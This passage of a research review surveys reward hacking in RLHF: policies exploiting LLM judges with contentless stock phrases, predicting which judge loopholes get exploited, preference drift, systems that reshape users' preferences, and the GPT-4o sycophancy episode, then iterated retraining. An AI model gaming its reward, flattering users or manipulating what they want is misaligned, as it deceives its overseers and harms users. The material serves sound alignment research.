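A tiny average error can still lead to high regret. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the starting policy writes answers worth 0.5 except for one in 10,000, which is worthless. The reward model scores the ordinary answers perfectly but gives the worthless one a 1. Its average error is 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no worthless answers. A policy that maximises the reward model's score writes only the worthless answer. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, the optimal policy still writes it 69% of the time, and the gold reward drops from 0.5 to about 0.16. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist under penalties of this kind.

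These results show that such failures are possible. How often they occur during training has to be measured, and it depends partly on how often the policy already produces outputs that the reward model scores incorrectly.

### Predicting which weaknesses a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used that idea to make predictions before training. The reward came from a judge, a language model that compares the policy's answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and accepts or rejects it. The researchers took 14 known patterns of worthless answer that judges sometimes accept. For each one they calculated its exposure:

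exposure = responses per step × share of the policy's responses that show the pattern × share of problems on which the judge accepts it

Each training step used 256 responses. If 3% of them show a pattern and the judge accepts it on 60% of problems, the exposure is about 4.6 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.3% of responses has an exposure of about 0.7. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern before the second, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

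The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses. The researchers therefore mixed the patterns into a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three random seeds, so that how often the policy wrote a pattern did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

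The 24 core runs covered every combination of four judges, two problem sets (hard and easy) and three seeds, and each lasted 300 steps. Nine more runs used three other judges, and three control runs used no mixed-in patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong answers that showed it and that the judge accepted rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks.

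| Measure taken before training | AUROC, core runs | First exploited pattern ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 of 12 runs |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 0.937 | 6 of 12 |
| Policy's rate of writing the pattern alone | 0.847 | 2 of 12 |
| Judge's static accuracy | 0.379 | cannot rank patterns |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Static accuracy did worse than guessing because the policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. The comparison is somewhat unfair to static accuracy, which is a single number for each judge and so can't distinguish between patterns for the same judge. The acceptance rate is a better comparison, and exposure's AUROC was only 0.037 higher. Exposure's advantage was clearer in predicting which pattern a policy would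 exploit first. The right-hand column covers all 12 runs with any exploitation, of which seven were core runs and five used the other judges.

Comparing two of the core judges directly tests whether static accuracy predicts accuracy during training. One was a small reasoning model, and the other was the same model fine-tuned to check answers, which raised its accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%. Both judges trained the same three starting policies. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds and the original with only one. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting some worthless answers. The fine-tuned judge accepted two patterns of worthless answers on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

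All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled eight answers to each problem and rewarded each one relative to the rest of its group. If the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), which is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the answers and 0.7 when it accepts nearly two-thirds. A worthless answer that the judge accepts therefore moves the policy much more on a hard problem, where the judge accepts few others. This means the same flawed judge can be safe to use with some sets of prompts but not others.

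The predictions also go out of date as the policy changes. In six further runs, the researchers mixed only two patterns into the fine-tuning data, at 3% to 3.8% of the total, and exposure correctly predicted which would be exploited first every time. But in three of those runs the second pattern had taken over by step 300, even though its initial exposure was at most 1.46 and no pattern below 1.92 had been exploited in the main runs. Once a policy shows the first pattern in most of its answers, that pattern earns only an average reward, and the policy can increase its reward by switching to one that the judge accepts more often.

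The policy exploited no pattern in 17 of the 24 core runs or in any of the three controls. One judge accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited that judge. The study covers one small policy and patterns the researchers already knew about. Larger policies may find other patterns, which an audit of a fixed list would miss.

### Accurate graders in runs that failed

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a training run that collapsed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the policy's answers with reference solutions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence from the starting policy surged. The policy had learned to write stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge kept rewarding them.

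After the training run, the researchers tested the judge on ten answers with no content. On grade-school arithmetic problems, it accepted them 87.6% of the time on average, and the one it accepted most often passed 90.9% of the time. The average was 51.4% on a mixed set of school and university subjects.

Ordinary validation did not reveal this. The same judge was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a public test for judges of this kind, and agreed closely with human graders on 500 answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A 7-billion-parameter judge that Zhao and colleagues trained to reject contentless answers scored 94.5% on VerifyBench. Across all their tests, it accepted such answers 0.1% of the time on average, while the larger judge accepted them 66.8% of the time. VerifyBench scores did not reflect this large difference in how safe the judges were to train against,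 presumably because benchmarks contain mostly genuine attempts.

A reward can also match the goal for hundreds of steps before diverging from it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions with a search tool. Its reward was a fixed formula, not a learned scorer. The formula added points for overlap with the correct answer and for basing the answer on the retrieved text, and subtracted points for excessive, repeated or malformed searches.

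| Step | Training reward | Exact match on held-out questions | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | about 26.8% | real progress |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | about 19.9% | answers look well grounded |
| 1,302 | collapse | poor | overlong, truncated outputs |
| 1,416 | second collapse | poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

Reward and accuracy began to split somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000, earlier than Verma's date of step 1,302, which is when the run visibly broke down. The table in the same chapter shows that exact match had already dropped by about seven points at step 1,000. A check at step 500 would have found nothing wrong, and the later drop didn't show in the reward curve.

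The agent could collect points for good search habits even when its answer was wrong, and those points were easier to earn than points for correct answers. Doubling the length limit didn't help because length was a symptom of this problem. Verma then made the points for search habits depend on a correct answer, and reports that the exploitation stopped. This is a practitioner's record of one project, but it shows why a good early result is weak evidence about the rest of a run.

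### Better validation accuracy without a better policy

The table from Razin and colleagues suggests that training a reward model on another model's outputs could raise its validation accuracy without making it more useful. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained three versions of a 32-billion-parameter judge on solutions to mathematics problems. One learned from solutions by the policy, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, another from solutions by a Llama model, and the third from solutions by a larger Qwen model. All three became more accurate on held-out solutions from their own source. The researchers then trained the policy against each version and averaged its scores on five mathematics competitions.

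| Reward model | Policy's average score |
|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 35.20 |
| Judge without extra training | 41.88 |
| Judge trained on Llama solutions | 41.08 |
| Judge trained on larger Qwen model's solutions | 40.41 |
| Judge trained on the policy's solutions | 43.41 |

Every judge improved the policy, but the two that had learned from another model's solutions did no better than the judge with no extra training, so their gains in validation accuracy brought no benefit. Differences of one or two points are small for tests of this kind, and the judge without extra training produced the best policy on one of the five competitions, so the result is better evidence that the extra accuracy failed to help than that it did harm. The policy's solutions were written before its training began, so even the best judge had not seen what the policy wrote later.

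Another experiment in the same paper shows a much larger effect. A small model trained to check whether two answers are equivalent agreed with human labels on 82.7% of 168 difficult cases. When Aggarwal and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems with complicated answers, such as matrices and equations, the policy's average benchmark score fell from 13.3 to 9.5. Training with a rule-based checker instead raised the score to 16.3, even though that checker agreed with the labels on only 6.0% of the same cases.

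The 6.0% is misleading because the researchers had selected cases on which the rule-based checker disagreed with a strong judge. Even so, the 82.7% did not predict what would happen in training. The low score may have the same cause as the collapse that Zhao and colleagues described. They found that this small checker accepted the same contentless answer on 87% of the problems from a mathematics competition. On a different training set, with mostly numerical answers, the small checker worked almost as well as a 120-billion-parameter judge.

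### A frozen judge that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, provide the best evidence that a validation score before training can predict accuracy during it. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, without seeing the reference answer. They adjusted its probabilities with two parameters, fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze it. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against the frozen judge for 100 steps of 256 answers each. In the background, they graded all 25,600 answers against an answer key to compare reward with correctness throughout the run.

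A judge is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its share of correct answers. The error was 0.048 on the mathematics answers used for the adjustment and 0.074 on the policy's answers during training. Fitting the adjustment to the mathematics answers lowers the error on them, but the increase is still modest. The same underlying model, used as an ordinary judge with the same adjustment procedure, had an error of 0.141 during training.

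The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. If the policy had been learning to exploit the judge, the reward should have risen relative to true accuracy. The underestimate probably did little harm, because the training algorithm subtracts the average reward of each group of answers, which cancels any constant error.

The policy's accuracy on a standard test of 500 problems also improved, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained on random rewards reached 72.8%. The gain was largest on the hardest problems, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. After training, the policy solved 31 problems that it had previously failed in all four attempts, and failed 15 that it had previously solved at least once. Its answers became about a quarter longer, which can be a sign of exploitation, but training on the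 answer key lengthened answers by almost the same amount. These results are strong evidence that a frozen judge can give a sound training signal while the policy changes.

But a hundred steps is a short run. The split in Verma's run appeared only after step 500, and the redundant reasoning reported in *R²PO* appeared late in a run measured up to step 3,000. Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern with less exposure takes proportionally longer to emerge, so a flaw that the policy triggers once in thousands of answers may have no visible effect in the first 25,600 answers. The policy was also much smaller than the judge, and the result comes from a single run by the company that built the judge.

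The judge was overconfident on harder problems. In a separate 50-step run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, while 17% of answers were correct. A drop in the share of correct answers is enough to cause this. Suppose some feature is three times as common in correct answers as in wrong ones. When 36% of answers are correct, as in the data used for the adjustment, an answer with that feature is correct 63% of the time. When 17% are correct, it is correct 38% of the time. A judge that keeps reporting 63% is then overconfident, even if it separates right from wrong as well as before. The policy still improved by 1.9 points, compared with 3.1 with the answer key. It showed no sign of exploiting the judge, since the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%.

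Mathematics problems with an answer key are also a favourable case, because each answer is right or wrong and a program can grade every one during training with very little compute. Summaries have no answer key, so the same check would need new human labels throughout the run. The judge was less reliable on code, which it had to assess without running. In a test on programs written by other models, only 74% of those it scored above 0.9 were correct.

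## What happens when human preferences change during or after training?

In most experiments so far, a frozen gold model or an answer key supplied the right score for each output, so that score could not change. But people's standards can change. When they do, a reward model may give wrong scores even to outputs from its own training data, and a KL penalty does not prevent this.

Preferences can change for reasons unrelated to the AI system, such as news events or a new mix of labellers. Labellers may also revise their criteria because of the outputs they have graded, and a deployed system can change what its users want. A remedy for one kind of change can be useless or harmful for another.

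### Giving old comparisons less weight

Standard fitting counts a comparison from three years ago as much as one from yesterday. If people have since changed their minds, the old verdict acts like a labelling error. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, proposed a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the direct alignment methods that train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons. Their version, non-stationary DPO, starts from a Bradley-Terry model whose scores depend on time:

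P(a preferred to b at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b, t) − R(a, t)))

The goal is to learn the scores for the present, time T, from comparisons that people made earlier. The method multiplies the prediction penalty for each comparison by

γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step of the verdict and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons date from step T − 1 and count fully. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 50 steps older counts for 0.95^50, or about 8% as much. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. The same weights can be used to fit a separate reward model.

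The importance weights of Ackermann and colleagues correct for a change in P(x), while these weights correct for a change in P(y|x).

Suppose developers collect the same number of comparisons at each of 100 time steps, and every preference reverses at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect current preferences, so a reward model that weights them all equally learns the old preferences. If each comparison's weight is instead multiplied by γ = 0.95 for every step of age, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the model learns the new preferences. In a 100-step dataset, the new preferences outweigh the old once they cover the last 14 steps, compared with 51 without discounting.

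Son and colleagues simulated changes much like this one. They used one public reward model to label pairs of responses before the change and another to label them afterwards, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the labelled pairs. When most labels changed and the change came late, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate at ranking test pairs than methods that ignored time. When no more than 70% of labels changed, it did about as well as ordinary DPO. In another test, answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of pairs correctly, against about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

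All of this drift was artificial, and the tests measured how well the models ranked pairs, not the quality of what they wrote. In one set of experiments, the researchers also calculated γ from the time of the change, which developers with real data would rarely know. Their formula gives about 0.76 for a change at step 81.

### What discounting costs

If preferences haven't changed, discounting older comparisons loses useful information. With γ = 0.95 and 100 equal time steps, the fitted scores are about as noisy as an ordinary fit to 39 steps, so roughly 60% of the labelling effort is wasted. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy in a test without drift, presumably because 10,000 comparisons were more than enough for the task. The lost information would matter more for types of output that appear in only a few comparisons.

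Their theory also suggests that learning under drift takes more data. They consider policies whose scores are a weighted sum of d features, and let the best weights move by a total of at most B over the whole period (a "variation budget"). For n comparisons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of the trained policy is at most proportional to

d × √B × n^(−1/4)

When preferences are fixed, standard methods achieve an upper limit that shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of comparisons. Halving that limit takes four times as many comparisons, while halving the limit under drift takes sixteen times as many. Both are upper limits, so the difference in practice could be smaller.

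The bound assumes a discount of γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). The paper's toy problem has eight features (d) and 100 time steps (T), and the best weights move by about 3.1 in total (B), so γ is about 0.94. The exact value hardly mattered there, as final accuracy was similar for every γ from 0.5 to 0.9. But developers need to know B to use the formula. If B is zero, the formula gives γ = 1, which means no discounting, and developers seldom know in advance that people's preferences will stay the same.

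Discounting by date also ignores what a comparison is about. Verdicts against giving dangerous instructions lose influence as quickly as verdicts about the length of summaries, unless labellers keep judging new examples of both. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, therefore treats how to weight old and new preferences as one of several decisions. Developers must also decide whether safety constraints should override newer preferences, and whether one averaged set of preferences can serve cultures that disagree.

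### Change or noise?

Discounting older verdicts assumes that recent ones are a better guide to what people want now. If people are only answering inconsistently, the older verdicts are just as informative, and developers should average all of them.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate the two. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed responses from the 404 participants who completed at least three of up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including the same six shown twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled.

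People gave a different answer from their usual one 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. If someone gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time, no reward model can predict their answer correctly more than 80% of the time, even without drift.

There was also some evidence of drift. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). For the 153 least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as they answered more questions. This trend was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions. Models fitted to individuals had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable participants.

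Some people changed in a consistent direction. The participants with steadier answers came to rely on fewer of the patients' features over time. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should adapt. Keswani and colleagues argue that developers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. They think reweighting like Son and colleagues' suits genuine changes of mind, and methods that tolerate random errors suit inconsistency. Two weeks is too short to show how much preferences change over years, and moral choices about patients may be more or less stable than opinions about a chatbot's answers.

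### Labellers who revise their criteria

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of a language model's outputs. The task was to extract entity names from tweets. Participants graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades. The researchers used the term *criteria drift* for what they saw, which was that participants worked out the criteria they needed for grading while they graded.

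Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of. Five also reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags when some outputs kept the symbol and others kept only the name. One person twice marked an output as bad, despite not thinking it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

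For a reward model, this weakens the distinction between covariate shift and real drift. Suppose labellers at first require every fact in a summary to be correct. The policy then learns to write richer summaries with an occasional small factual error, and after reading hundreds of them the labellers decide that such errors are acceptable. They would now judge some of the original pairs differently. The policy's outputs changed P(x), which in turn changed P(y|x). Comparisons from before and after the change contradict each other, and reweighting them to match the current policy's outputs won't fix this.

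Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more time, because people adapted them to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. They suggest having people reconsider earlier grades after a criterion changes. Their study was small and qualitative, though, and didn't measure how many grades the revised criteria would have reversed. A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), found that both experts and lay users revised their criteria after seeing outputs and became more likely to add ones about formatting and readability. The study doesn't establish whether they had discovered what they wanted or were fitting their criteria to the examples in front of them. If they were fitting them to the examples, the older criteria might be better to train on.

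Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, followed expert judges for longer. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea, then to repeat the task a median of 23 days later. The human-written idea was the same both times, which the participants didn't know in advance. The two sets of ratings for it agreed only moderately (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). A change in one person's rating had to exceed 4.4 points on the ten-point scale to stand out from noise. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant.

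Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first batch. But after subtracting each person's change in rating for the one idea they rated in both rounds, the gain became a loss of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to one snapshot of human judgement improved ratings only temporarily. The evidence for this is weak, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain. Each correction is also very noisy because it depends on a single idea. The study shows more convincingly that a gain of this size means little without a repeated item for comparison.

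The importance that participants gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change significantly between rounds. This doesn't contradict the findings on criteria drift, because the questionnaire fixed the eight qualities in advance, so participants could change how they weighted them but could not add new ones.

### Systems that change what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies preference changes caused by the AI system itself. The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's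 actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

In one example, an AI system can either show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the theories at −100 in his natural state. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100, and he returns to his natural state if the system stops. If doing nothing is worth 0, a system that adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step can earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in three steps by showing him theories, and 100 more with every further step. The system maximises its reward by converting Bob, although he would have objected at the start and, once converted, would object to the system doing nothing. No behaviour is best by both of Bob's standards, so someone has to decide which standard the system should use.

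Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding, and find a defect in each.

| Whose preferences count | Main defect |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any influence that the person comes to endorse |
| The person's at the start | Entrenches old preferences, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
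| The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | Makes the system less capable and still permits some manipulation, such as clickbait |
| One set that someone has chosen as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still push the person away from that set |
| All that the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI at least as highly as doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

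A reward model that developers fit once and then freeze comes closest to the third row. If Bob is already a believer when he gives his labels, the system learns to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to win him back if he loses interest. Fitting the reward model again later may not help, because if the system has kept Bob a believer, he will give the same labels. This objective can also make someone miserable. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that follows his original wish makes him a poet and keeps him one.

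Ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles the second row because labellers judge a response after reading it. Anything in the response that persuades them earns reward, including flattery and false confidence.

Limiting how far ahead the system plans is only a partial solution. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a permanent change in someone's preferences would raise the average reward per step, a system that maximises moment-to-moment ratings will cause the change once its planning horizon is long enough. The extra reward at every step eventually outweighs any one-off loss. A short horizon removes this incentive, but it also makes the system ignore delayed harm. Clickbait, for example, raises engagement today but reduces the user's trust later.

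The last row of the table is the researchers' own proposal. Among the policies that pass its test, it selects one that can't be improved by one standard without doing worse by another. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The researchers don't recommend their proposal for every case. They expect that developers will have to choose between being very cautious and making explicit judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable, and suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. They are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count.

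The examples show that each objective can fail, as the researchers acknowledge, but not how often it would fail in practice. The defects concern policies that maximise their objective perfectly, while a trained policy may never discover how to influence anyone. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a chatbot that someone has just asked a question. And the model can't directly represent a preference about change itself, such as Bob's wish not to become a believer by this route, which might settle some of the ambiguous cases. The researchers also point out that a different story with the same numbers could make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone can't identify manipulation.

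Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, examine what happens when an assistant with an outdated picture of its user also influences that user. In their model, the values that suit society's conditions change at a steady speed v. At each step the user closes a share w of the gap to those values, and the assistant closes a share λ of the gap between its picture and the user's current values. The assistant also pulls the user back towards its picture with strength α. In the long run, the user lags behind by

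v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the paper's default values of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the user lags 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 20 steps. If the assistant updated faster, with λ = 0.5, it would be 24. The assistant's update rule is a form of exponential discounting with γ = 1 − λ, so discounting old data faster reduces the lag.

The assistant's estimate of the user's views lags behind the user by v/λ, or 10 steps with the default values, regardless of α. A developer who compared this estimate with the user's current views would find the same small gap whether or not the assistant was holding the user back. A system's agreement with people's current preferences is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't influenced them.

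In simulations of 1,000 users with sudden changes in conditions, recovery times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. But the model contains no data about real people. It also assumes there is a best set of values to follow and that the assistant only pulls people towards their past, so more influence can only make things worse. A real assistant might also tell people about changes they had missed.

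### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

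The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

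The standard evaluations before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process, and said it would block launches over such problems even when user tests looked good.

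The episode shows that people can rate an answer highly when they read it and still not want a chatbot that behaves that way, but it doesn't show that anyone's preferences changed. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues more generally that judgements collected during an interaction can mislead when the consequences of an answer appear only later. Discounting old comparisons would not have helped, and might have made things worse, because the misleading labels were new. OpenAI's explanation is the company's own early assessment. It gives no figures and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

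OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should penalise flattery that people soon tire of. But Carroll and colleagues' argument about longer horizons applies to this measure too. A system can raise long-term satisfaction by serving people better or by changing what satisfies them, and someone who has come to depend on an assistant's approval may still report being satisfied a year later.

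## Does retraining the reward model on fresh outputs keep it accurate?

Retraining on fresh comparisons makes a reward model more accurate on what the policy currently writes, but it doesn't eliminate overoptimisation. In the first systematic study of repeated retraining, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, and the benefit depended heavily on how the policy was initialised each round. Several cheaper methods update the reward model without new human labels, but they need another way to keep its scores consistent with what people want.

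### Iterated RLHF as an algorithm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a loop in which round k goes like this:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a labeller marks the better one.
2. Developers decide which of the comparisons from rounds 1 to k to train on.
3. They train a new reward model on those comparisons, starting from the same base model every time.
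4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the resulting score.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 each involve a choice, and the study compared several options for each.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | The latest round's only; all rounds pooled; an equal sample from each round, with the total held constant |
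| Reward models | The latest only; the average score of all; the lowest score that any of them gives; one model with averaged parameters |
| Policy's starting point | The original starting policy; the latest policy; a point between the last round's first and final parameters |

Every round collects the same number of comparisons, so labelling costs the same whichever ones developers keep. Pooling comparisons from all rounds only makes the reward model slower to train, since round four uses four times as much data as round one. Averaging the reward models' scores, or taking the lowest, requires running every model on every output.

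Restarting the policy from the original checkpoint discards the previous round's training, including any unwanted behavior the policy learned. Continuing from the latest policy keeps that training and lets the policy move further from the original checkpoint, because the KL penalty then measures distance from the new starting point, and these distances add up over the rounds.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

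Wolf and colleagues used a frozen 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the researchers collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds, except for one configuration that used four seeds.

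When the policy restarted from the original checkpoint each time, retraining clearly helped. First-round policies collapsed beyond about 200 nats, where their gold scores turned negative. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive even at high divergence. This was true even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in round one, so more data can't be the whole explanation. Comparisons of the current policy's outputs were worth more than comparisons of the starting policy's. (This is the configuration with four seeds.)

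Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This seems to be mostly because the pooled set was larger. It had 4,000 comparisons by round four, and a sample of 1,000 spread evenly over the rounds did only slightly better than the latest 1,000. The study didn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of pooling a developer could get by labelling more at the start. The first-round reward models may also have been unusually weak, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance and these had only 1,000. A developer who starts with 100,000 might gain less from the next round.

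Combining reward models made little difference with the 70-million-parameter proxies. With the larger proxies, using the average or the lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

The gains from retraining shrank after the third round, and the remaining errors were concentrated where the policy had moved furthest. The researchers found these errors by putting proxy and gold scores on the same scale and comparing their full distributions, because scores with the same average can still disagree about which outputs are best. The distributions became more alike as the policy approached the kind of output in the reward model's training data, then diverged again as it moved on. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

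### Where the policy restarts

Continuing from the latest policy gave the worst results. These policies overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted from the original checkpoint, with the same sampling of comparisons, improved every round. Starting from an intermediate point gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

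Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. If a policy produces nearly the same response every time, reinforcement learning has few alternatives to reward, however accurate the new reward model is. The new comparisons would presumably also be less informative, because the labeller would be choosing between near copies.

This seems to conflict with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose policies improved when the KL penalty's reference point moved to the current policy. The most likely explanation is that the reference moved while the policy was still improving, which preserved its progress, whereas building on a policy that has already collapsed preserves the damage. If that's right, developers who want to continue from the latest policy need to stop each round before the gold reward peaks, and finding that point requires fresh labels.

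### How far small models can be trusted here

The study's policies and reward models are tiny by current standards, but some of its findings probably carry over to larger models. The advantage of pooling fits Gao and colleagues' results, in which more comparisons helped and the policy's size hardly affected where the gold reward peaked. The ranking of the other options is less certain, because it changed even between 70 and 160 million parameters. Starting from an intermediate point worked much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds it could match a full restart.

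A small policy also finds only simple exploits. A more capable one might find a new weakness after every retraining. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the reward model is slowly becoming accurate or is in a repeating cycle of new exploits and retraining.

The simulated labeller's preferences stayed fixed, which favours pooling data from all rounds. If people's preferences had shifted between rounds one and four, the discounting that Son and colleagues proposed would instead give older data less weight. A developer needs to know whether preferences have shifted to choose between the two approaches.

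### What developers have reported

According to Wolf and colleagues, a 2022 Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant was the first to use iterated RLHF to make reward models more robust. Anthropic's researchers had found that their reward model was poorly calibrated among high-scoring responses, which they attributed to a lack of data in that range. They collected more comparisons from improved policies and restarted the policy from its original checkpoint each time. Restarting this way later proved the most robust option in the small-scale study. Wolf and colleagues call the method widespread in industry, but the industry papers they cite date from 2019 to 2022, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

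Some developers avoid the problem by not using a learned scorer. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model only with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a number is right or code passes its tests. Such checks don't lose accuracy when the policy moves away from a training set, although a policy can still exploit a badly written one, as in the *R²PO* case. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach works only in limited domains.

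Researchers at Google, ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Scale AI have contributed to papers on ways to keep a reward model up to date with fewer resources. The papers report research experiments and don't show how the companies train their products.

### Adapting to new outputs without labels

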